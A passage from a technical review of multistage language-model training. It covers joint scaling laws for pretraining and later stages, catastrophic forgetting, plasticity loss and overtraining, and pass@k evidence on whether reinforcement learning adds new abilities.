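Mikami and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the multiplicative form. Earlier theory assumed that fine-tuning leaves part of the network frozen, so errors in that part remain and the errors of the two stages add. If fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, pretraining only supplies a starting point, and enough real data can eventually remove its errors. For a simplified two-layer network, they proved an upper bound on the error that has the multiplicative form.

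Three years later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, applied the multiplicative law to language models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for translation and summarisation. Their results barely distinguish the multiplicative law from the additive one, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that pretraining and fine-tuning multiply. When the team varied the amount of pretraining data, the average error on held-out translation runs was 0.0068 for the multiplicative law and 0.0069 for the additive one. The additive law did slightly better for fine-tuning of the whole model, where the argument about starting points should apply. The multiplicative law did clearly better only when the team varied model size.

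### A longer first stage, a weaker second

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested directly for an interaction in more than 450 training runs. They first trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text. In some runs, the second stage was continual pretraining, meaning further next-token prediction on code or mathematics. In others, they enlarged the trained model, either by widening its layers or by stacking (copying the existing layers on top of themselves), and continued training it on web text.

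They fitted four formulas for each kind of second stage. One of these, the hybrid, adds a floor to the law from Mikami's team. The errors below, in thousandths, show how far each formula was off when they fitted it to all runs but one and predicted the one left out. All the runs start from a base model of 100 million parameters.

| Second stage | Additive | Hybrid | Multiplicative | With interaction |
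|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Code mixed with 25% web text | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Code, starting before the learning rate fell | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Widening to twice the size | 9.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Stacking to twice the size | 10.3 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Stacking to four times the size | 8.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Stacking, starting before the learning rate fell | 10.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

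The interaction form has the lowest error in every row. It has five constants to fit, as do the additive and hybrid forms, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its lead over them. Its lead over the plain multiplicative law is modest for code and large for stacking. Liew and Kato also tried counting all tokens alike, using $D_1 + D_2$ in a single power law. For code, this gave an error of 21 thousandths, more than ten times that of the interaction form.

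In all eight cases, $a_3$ was positive. A longer first stage gave the second a better start, but each further token in the second stage then reduced the loss less. With illustrative constants of $a_2 = 0.10$ and $a_3 = 0.01$, and $D_1$ in billions of tokens, the second-stage exponent after a first stage of 10 billion tokens is $0.10 - 0.01 \times \ln 10$, or 0.077. Ten times more second-stage data then removes about 16% of the reducible loss. After a first stage of 100 billion tokens, the exponent is 0.054 and the same increase removes about 12%. Without the interaction term, it would remove 21% in both cases.

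These constants probably exaggerate the effect for large models. With them, the return would fall to zero at about 22 trillion first-stage tokens, and developers already pretrain on amounts not far below that. The separate fits for the small base model gave values of $a_3$ between 0.004 and 0.028, but when Liew and Kato fitted one law across all their model sizes, $a_3$ was only 0.001 for code and 0.003 for stacking. With those values, ten times more code removes about 21% of the data-dependent part of the loss whether the first stage used 10 or 100 billion tokens. For stacking, the reduction is about 11% after 10 billion first-stage tokens and 9% after 100 billion.

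### When starting again is better

A base model with a worse second-stage exponent may eventually fall behind a model trained from scratch. Liew and Kato compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with models they had grown to that size from half a billion parameters. All the grown models had lower loss at small second-stage budgets, but their loss curves flattened as the budget rose, and the model trained from scratch overtook them.

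They then used the fitted laws to estimate where this happens in larger models. Their benchmark was the budget $D^*$ that solves

$$L_{2N}^{\text{scratch}}(D^*) = L_N^{\text{grown}}(D^*, D^*)$$

On the right, a model of $N$ parameters trains on $D^*$ tokens, doubles in size and trains on $D^*$ more. On the left, a model that starts at the doubled size trains on $D^*$ tokens once. When the two losses are equal, the first stage has given no benefit. $D^*$ is estimated at 13 trillion tokens for a base model of 100 billion parameters, and the paper's approximate formula gives nearly 90 trillion for one of 1 billion. Larger models would therefore lose the benefit of reuse after fewer tokens, but the estimate for 100 billion parameters is extrapolated from models a hundred times smaller.

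The law also predicts that if the second stage is long enough, a base model with less first-stage training will end with a lower loss than one with more. More first-stage training lowers the final loss only while $a_1$ is greater than $a_3 \ln D_2$. The published coefficients for stacking put the crossover at about 4 trillion second-stage tokens, but this estimate is very sensitive to $a_3$. Changing $a_3$ from 0.003 to 0.0025 would move the crossover beyond 1,000 trillion tokens.

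Liew and Kato looked for a point where the curves cross but did not find one. They grew a 15-million-parameter model and trained it on up to 28 billion tokens, at which point random variation between runs was as large as the differences they wanted to measure. They also grew models from half a billion parameters to 1 billion. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, the base model with 74 billion first-stage tokens led the one with 9 billion by 0.0083 in loss. After 258 billion, the lead was 0.0043. Under a plain multiplicative law, the lead would have shrunk by only a few percent, in step with the reducible loss. The curves therefore converge as the interaction term implies, but it is unknown whether they ever cross.

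They also accept that the formula must fail for a long enough first stage. With the stacking coefficients, the second-stage exponent would turn negative beyond about $10^{17}$ first-stage tokens, meaning that more second-stage training would raise the loss. They expect the formula to break down well before that point. They can only partly explain the weakening. Base models with more training had larger gradients in the second stage, a possible sign of the lost plasticity that other researchers have studied.

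A separate study supports the idea that one kind of pretraining can stand in for another. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, pretrained a model on general text, copied it, and trained each copy on one of 16 groups of similar documents. In their law the general tokens $D$ and the specialised tokens $D_k$ enter the same sum:

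$$L = \dots + \frac{A}{D_k^{\alpha_1} + c\,D^{\alpha_2}} + \dots$$

A specialised document makes less difference as the amount of general text the model has seen increases. The omitted terms cover model size and a floor on the loss that falls with specialised training. After fitting the law to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Seto and colleagues predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. As the total token budget grew, the best share for general pretraining fell, though the number of general pretraining tokens still rose. This is weaker evidence than Liew and Kato's comparison, because the formula assumes that the two kinds of text can replace each other.

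### Pretraining and RL in chess

The evidence in the other direction comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues chose the game because small models can play it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move of its solution was correct.

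The joint law is based on 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Few of the RL runs lasted long enough to level off, so the team could not fit the whole sigmoid. Instead, they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute, then asked what determined its height and slope.

Pretraining loss predicted the height very well. The lower a model's loss before fine-tuning, the higher its pass@1 after a given amount of RL, and the two rankings agreed more closely as RL compute grew (the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 in size). The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The result is

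$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $R$ is pass@1, $L_{\text{pt}}$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. The reference level $C_{\text{ref}}$ is $10^{20}$ operations. The two functions are

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}, \qquad g(N,T) = \alpha_g + \beta_g \log_{10} T + \gamma_g \log_{10} N$$

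At the reference level, a pretraining loss of 0.50 gives a pass@1 of 24%, and a loss of 0.45 gives 43%. The constant $\beta_g$ measures the interaction between pretraining tokens and RL compute. It stayed between 0.016 and 0.019 when Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time. This means that with ten times more pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute raises pass@1 by nearly two additional percentage points. Larger models also gained faster from RL, but the effect of size was weaker.

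The strongest claim about compounding requires this kind of interaction, but the effect is too small to stop the gain per unit of compute from falling. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute first adds 5 points, and the developer multiplies both pretraining tokens and RL compute by ten in every round. With $\beta_g$ at 0.017, the gains from RL in the first three rounds are 5, 6.7 and 8.4 points. Each gain is larger than the last but takes ten times as much compute, so the gain per unit of compute falls by almost 90% each time. The interaction bends the curve upwards only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and only until scores approach their ceiling.

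### How to divide the budget

If pretraining makes RL more productive, a developer with a fixed compute budget should not start RL too early. In the chess runs, the best results at low budgets came from using nearly all the compute for pretraining. As budgets grew, further pretraining helped less and less, and the best runs used a larger share of compute for RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

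The team used the fitted law to predict the results of training plans it had not run. It considered 13 model sizes and 260 budgets, with about 400 ways of dividing each budget. The best share of the budget to give to RL rose from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. Shares close to the best one work almost as well, and the trend towards RL remained when the team allowed for this.

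Those shares are well above the 3.75% of pretraining compute that Khatri's team estimated for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but a chess model is a poor guide to the right share for a language model. In chess, loss fell more than twice as fast with extra data as in the original Chinchilla estimate for text, so it reached its floor sooner in pretraining. The best share also depends on the goal. RL hardly improved the larger models' pass@16, the share of puzzles a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often helped more.

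In theory, the best RL share need not keep rising with the budget either. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, calculated how best to divide a training budget among three stages for a simplified learner. Pretraining finds useful features in unlabelled data. Supervised fine-tuning then corrects each of the learner's decisions, sometimes wrongly, and RL gives a reward only when a whole sequence of decisions is correct. The best RL share could rise over one range of budgets and fall over another. Noisier labels in the supervised stage shifted the best division towards RL.

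### Does the pattern hold outside chess?

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and took 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards. They then gave each checkpoint the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in chess, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher on 500 held-out problems after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

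This evidence is encouraging but limited. All the checkpoints came from one run of one model, so the experiment could not test the effect of model size. Much of the pretraining text was mathematics, the subject of the RL problems, so a model pretrained on more general text might gain less from each additional token.

The chess law has a weakness too, in that it predicts less accurately for a model larger than those it was fitted to. When the team left out all runs of one model size and predicted them from the rest, typical errors were 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. Predicting the largest size most resembles what developers need to do, which is to forecast the performance of a model bigger than any so far.

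### Long documents and an additive law

A third result falls between these two. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (October 2026), Qiao, Xu and colleagues studied a stage that teaches a model to use long documents. They pretrained models on passages of about 4,000 tokens, then continued training on passages of about 32,000. They measured the loss only on the 1.4% of test tokens that a model needs distant text to predict well.

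With $D_s$ for short-passage tokens and $D_l$ for long-passage tokens, the law that predicted best was

$$L_{\text{long}} = A\,N^{-a} + B_s\,D_s^{-b_s} + B_l\,D_l^{-b_l} + C$$

Each stage has a separate term, so neither changes the return to the other. The team fitted this law to 100 combinations of model size and token budgets and predicted nine runs of a model more than three times larger. The average error was 1.7%. Three alternatives did worse on the same runs:

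| Form | Average error on the larger model |
|---|---|
| Additive | 1.7% |
| All tokens counted alike | 2.4% |
| Short-passage tokens converted at a fixed rate | 2.9% |
| Long-passage term also depends on model size | 3.5% |

One formula that linked the two stages did slightly better here, at 1.6%, but it was much worse at predicting the second-largest model from the three smaller ones (3.6% against 1.4%).

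The result contradicts Liew and Kato less directly than it may seem to, because Qiao and colleagues tested several interactions but not the one in which $\ln D_1$ changes the exponent. Their most impressive forecast followed the largest model to about 100 billion long-passage tokens, eight times the longest second stage in the fit, with an average error of 0.7%. That run shows that the second stage continues to bring predictable gains, but because the first stage had a fixed length, it doesn't show whether a longer one would have changed the rate.

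The fitted floor $C$ is also negative, although a real loss cannot be. For a 10-billion-parameter model, one version of the law predicts zero loss after 11 trillion tokens in each stage. The team therefore presents the law as a description of the range they measured. Within that range, the gains were useful. Scores on a long-document benchmark were still rising at the end of the run, and most of the benefit remained after later fine-tuning.

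### Why the results disagree

The type of second stage is probably part of the explanation. In next-token prediction, even a weak model can learn something from every token. In RL with an all-or-nothing reward, a weak model learns little because it rarely succeeds. In the simplified learner of Patel and colleagues, an attempt with $k$ steps earns a reward with probability $p^k$, where $p$ is the chance of getting one step right. With six steps, raising $p$ from 70% to 90% raises the share of rewarded attempts from 12% to 53%. A better-prepared model therefore has more than four times as many successes to learn from during RL, an effect with no equivalent in continual pretraining. Patel and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning shortened the slow start of RL in the same way, both in their equations and in a 1-billion-parameter language model learning grade-school arithmetic problems.

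Whether returns diminish can also depend on the measure. Liew and Kato measured loss, whereas the chess law predicts pass@1, and the two do not move in proportion. In the fitted function $f$, lowering pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises pass@1 by 10 points, while a smaller drop, from 0.50 to 0.46, raises it by 14. So the same two stages could show diminishing returns in loss and rising returns in pass@1.

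A model's distance from its ceiling can by itself make longer pretraining appear to raise or lower the RL slope, because the RL sigmoid is steepest in the middle. Suppose longer pretraining only moves a model along this curve. Moving it from 10% to 30% of its eventual RL gain would more than double the measured slope, while moving it from 70% to 90% would cut the slope by more than half. Shen and colleagues fitted their law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, where few models were near either end. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models were already close to their ceiling and had small slopes, although the correlation with pretraining tokens stayed positive overall.

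This does not seem to explain the whole chess result, because better pretraining appears to have raised the curve itself as well as moving models along it. The RL runs for the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten versions of that model with different amounts of pretraining, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and it was generally higher for versions with lower pretraining loss.

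The studies with a clear result for or against an interaction used models of similar size, from tens of millions to about a billion parameters, so scale is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement. Heavy pretraining also does not always weaken the next stage. Qiao and colleagues gave their base models 90 to 450 tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule of about twenty, and still needed no interaction term. The learning rate might also explain the disagreement, because Liew and Kato raised it again at the start of the second stage and the long-document study did not. But when Liew and Kato began from checkpoints saved before the rate had fallen, the interaction remained, with its coefficient unchanged for code and roughly halved for stacking.

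The content of the first stage may matter more than its length. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, using models trained on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Pretraining on ordinary jets lowered the loss in the second stage but left the best way to allocate compute there almost unchanged. Adding jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles changed the allocation considerably. The optimal amount of second-stage data then grew as compute to the power 0.78, up from 0.48. A joint law that includes only the number of first-stage tokens could not account for this change.

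Some of the disagreement may also come from how the laws were fitted. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines laws in which model size and data interact. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and data rise together and the fit cannot separate their effects. An interaction term makes the problem worse, and researchers may need at least three different ratios to estimate it. The same reasoning applies to the token budgets of two training stages. Liew and Kato and the long-document team both varied the two budgets independently, on five-by-five grids, so their laws are better founded than a fit to a few finished models would be. A commercial developer usually lengthens every stage at once from one model to the next, and could not recover the interaction from those models alone.

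## How one training stage can undo or hinder another

The joint laws predict how well a model does on the material of its second stage, but they leave out the skills it already had, which can get worse. In catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites old skills and lowers scores on earlier tasks. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time improves less from the same amount of new training than it once did. In catastrophic overtraining, longer pretraining makes a model fragile, so it scores better than an earlier checkpoint before fine-tuning but worse afterwards.

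### Forgetting

A network's skills share the same parameters. Fine-tuning changes those parameters only to make the new examples more probable, so each step can also change the model's answers to old questions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this in a toy model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight $\beta$, and a new one, with weight $1-\beta$. If supervised fine-tuning uses only new examples, the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero, even though the model could represent both behaviours.

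Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the others, as well as on mathematics and safety. The supervised runs used correct answers from a larger Llama model, and the RL runs used GRPO. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
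|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

To find out why RL caused less forgetting, the team changed one part of it at a time. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less but forgot similarly little. The remaining candidate was the data, since RL trains on answers the model is currently producing. Supervised training on answers from the starting model still caused heavy forgetting, but generating new answers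 with the current model before each pass removed most of it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a mechanism. Many different sets of answers can solve a new task equally well. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever set the demonstrations contain, however unlike its own. RL can reinforce only answers that the model already gives with some probability, so it tends to reach a solution near its starting point. The team measured the distance by the KL divergence

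$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to answer $y$ on a question $x$ from the new task. In a small network that sorted images of digits into even and odd, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models it explained 71%. The team also wrote labels for the digits that solved the task while staying as close as possible to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL.

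Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account. Training on demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers probably resembled the demonstrations. But Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that changes to a network's internal circuits are part of the explanation, since RL left more of these circuits intact in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

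Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the gap comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. A lower learning rate with smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the best setting for that task, but 9.27 points higher on old skills. They also repeated the Llama run on general knowledge, the worst case in the table, and found settings at which supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO with almost no forgetting.

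Supervised training need not destroy old skills, but training on the model's own answers preserves them better. Joshi and colleagues tested one such method, self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen the demonstration guides the model's own attempts. On law-exam questions, with the loss of old skills capped at 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3. Most of the forgetting appeared in tasks where the model had to write code, solutions or safe replies, while multiple-choice scores fell less. Some of the lost skill may therefore still be in the model but harder to elicit.

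Forgetting does not always build up over many stages. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on science, tool use and law in turn without serious losses. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) tested longer sequences on models that both interpret and generate images. The models largely retained seven image-interpretation tasks. One model, Chameleon, fell from 38% to 21% on a general benchmark after training on captions, then rose to 63% by the end. But when the models learned to draw 19 specific subjects one after another, image quality for the first subject collapsed, falling from 0.81 to 0.09 in BAGEL. Each subject came with only a handful of pictures, whereas the interpretation tasks had large training sets and shared many features.

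Much of the forgetting happens early in a training stage. *FOREVER* (2026) found that, over ten consecutive tasks, the loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps and by 0.0010 per step between steps 120 and 180. Ending a stage a little sooner may therefore prevent less forgetting than one would expect.

### Lost plasticity

Psychologists showed around 2000 that neural networks can lose their ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this in modern networks. They trained a network to distinguish pairs of classes drawn from 1,000 classes of photographs, such as cats and houses, one pair after another. Because the difficulty stayed the same over time, falling scores meant the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of photographs correctly on early tasks. By the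 2,000th task, it did either only slightly better than a simple linear model or worse than one, depending on the learning rate.

Continued training can hurt performance even when the task stays the same. The team also used RL to train a simulated ant to walk on a floor that never changed. Its rewards rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

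In the proposed mechanism, weights grow during training, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. Some units also become almost inactive on every input, and training barely adjusts them because they contribute little to the output. The remaining units become more alike, which leaves fewer distinct features for building a new skill. Dohare's networks showed all these changes.

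Dohare's team judged a systematic study of large language models too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) have since tested smaller ones, with 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding token embeddings. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then of Chinese, and so on through eight languages. It repeated this cycle up to 48 times with fresh samples. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

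In all but the smallest models, experience with other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later it made Vietnamese harder. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The fitted onset is

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $T$ counts blocks of 5 billion tokens and $P$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger keeps its plasticity for only about 6.7 times as many tokens. Extrapolation puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. These figures mark where a decline would start, not where learning stops, and the measured effect was small enough that differences between languages often hid it.

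Training on all eight languages mixed also produced a decline, so abrupt switches are not the only cause. The mechanism from the earlier networks does not fully explain the decline. The 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse after its share of inactive units had stopped rising, and in the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning deteriorated.

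### Overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it did up to 3% worse than the other at following instructions and about 2% worse on several reasoning and knowledge tests, matching a model with half as much pretraining. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens in the same test.

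The public checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. The team therefore trained small models from scratch, each on a full schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more harm the longer a model had trained. With enough pretraining, the extra harm exceeded the gain from the extra text.

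Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the harm by the curvature of the loss. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the move. A model in a narrow valley loses more from the same move than one in a wide valley. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.45, but the sharper curvature raises the cost of fine-tuning from 0.05 to 0.12. The longer-trained model then ends at 2.57, behind the other's 2.55.

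Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the valley becomes narrower partly because developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In basic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training cannot settle where the curvature is above about $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side. Halving the rate doubles the maximum curvature at which training can settle. This lets the model reach a lower loss, but at a point where later changes do more damage. The theory does not strictly cover the optimisers that developers use for language models, though measurements support the same conclusion.

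Overtraining can also occur without any change in the learning rate. In a simplified linear network, Springer and colleagues show that pretraining learns features one at a time, and that fine-tuning changes only features the network has already learned. Suppose pretraining needs a feature at strength 1 and the new task needs it at strength 3. If the network has not learned the feature, its absence adds $1^2 = 1$ to the pretraining loss. If it has, fine-tuning moves the strength to 3, which adds $(3-1)^2 = 4$. Learning the feature therefore makes the final model worse at its original task whenever the new task needs more than twice the original strength and nothing restrains fine-tuning.

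Researchers disagree about how overtraining relates to plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining and loss of plasticity as the same problem, and they predict that it begins in a 1-billion-parameter model at close to the 2.5 trillion tokens beyond which OLMo-1B declined. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more prone both to learn new features and to lose old ones. Task scores can help distinguish the two explanations. A decline only on old tasks suggests fragility, while a smaller gain on the new task suggests lost plasticity. OLMo-1B did worse on both the old tasks and the new one.

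### What the remedies cost

Replay, which mixes old data into new training, is the best-tested remedy for forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model can generate its own replay data. Given only the marker that opens a document, a small Llama model produced text like its pretraining data. The team then taught it Verilog, a language for describing hardware, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge benchmarks. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using both original training data and self-generated samples to protect Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model, against forgetting.

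Replay requires extra computation on old text at every step. It can offset some of this by making a high learning rate safe, so that training needs fewer steps. But some forms of replay can increase forgetting. When Marek's team trained the Llama model to predict another developer's pretraining text, instead of only holding its predictions steady, it forgot more than with no replay. Replay also does not restore the speed of learning. The interaction in Liew and Kato's law remained when a quarter of the second-stage text came from the first stage.

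Developers can lower the learning rate without training on old data, but at small rates, halving it roughly doubles the number of training steps. They also have to test the model's old skills to find a good setting. Joshi and colleagues cut that search from 21 settings to four, and lost nothing on two tasks and 2.7 points on the third.

To address fragility, a developer can change pretraining, either by starting the next stage from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell or by never lowering the rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the second option with models of two sizes. Before fine-tuning, they scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models trained with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint does not remove the slowdown in further pretraining.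 Liew and Kato still found it for both code and stacked models.

Watts and colleagues instead steered training towards wider valleys in the loss landscape. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, first nudges the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original parameters. Computing two gradients roughly doubles the compute needed for each step. But the team used the method only for the last 50 billion tokens, on a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion, so it added little more than 1% to the total compute. It reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

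To counter lost plasticity, Dohare's team reset a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. In an image-recognition task that kept adding classes, an ordinary network ended 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, and resetting units closed that gap. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest similar methods for language models but did not test them. Liew and Kato found that adding units to a model helps only at first.

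Merging avoids some of these problems by training specialist models in parallel from the same starting point and then combining their parameters. One specialist's training can't overwrite another's, but the merged model can lose some of their skills, and the K2-Horizon team had to fine-tune its merged model afterwards.

### A hard limit or an avoidable loss

Forgetting becomes unavoidable when a network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on English text and then taught it Spanish while mixing in some English, a technique called replay. The model learned Spanish without getting worse at English when it had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, but after 17,000 tokens per parameter, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Larger models have more capacity, but developers train some small models for very long periods because small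 models are cheap to run, and those are the most likely to reach this limit.

When a model has spare capacity, forgetting is largely avoidable. Evidence from models of about a billion parameters suggests that much of the damage from overtraining is avoidable too. It is less clear whether lost plasticity can be fixed, because nobody has shown a cure in large language models. But lost plasticity limits only the network that has it. A developer can train a new network on the old and new data together, although this requires another full pretraining run. These failures therefore don't limit progress from one model to the next, but they can make it harder to keep adding stages to the same model.

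## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Even a model that forgets nothing might gain little from repeated RL. A pretrained model can already produce correct answers to many problems that it usually gets wrong. If RL only makes those answers more frequent, pretraining sets the limit on what RL can achieve, and each round leaves less for the next to gain. If RL also gives the model new abilities, one round can make more problems solvable in the next.

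### What many attempts reveal

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers give a model $k$ attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share it solves at least once. For a single problem that each attempt solves independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.02$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it fails 128 times in a row is $0.98^{128}$, or about 8%. Its pass@128 on that problem is therefore about 92%, compared with a pass@1 of 2%.

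RL can change one measure without changing the other. Take an invented benchmark with 80 easier problems and 20 harder ones:

| | Success per attempt, easier | Success per attempt, harder | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 24% | 98% |
| RL leaves the harder problems unchanged | 60% | 2% | 48% | 98% |
| RL makes the harder problems worse | 60% | 0.1% | 48% | 82% |
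| RL improves the harder problems | 60% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Pass@1 roughly doubles in all three RL cases, but their prospects for the next round of training differ greatly, because RL needs some successes to reinforce. With 16 attempts at each problem, the algorithm gets at least one success 81% of the time when $p$ is 10%, 28% when $p$ is 2%, and only 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%.

### The pretrained model catches up

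*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that RL only concentrates existing abilities. It compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

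A model can reach the right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind rare successes. The original model had solved 25 grade-school problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The figure for the RL-trained model was 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on these problems. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems.

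Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its original version at every number of attempts. This makes the RL result more convincing, because it shows that the test can detect new abilities when training adds them.

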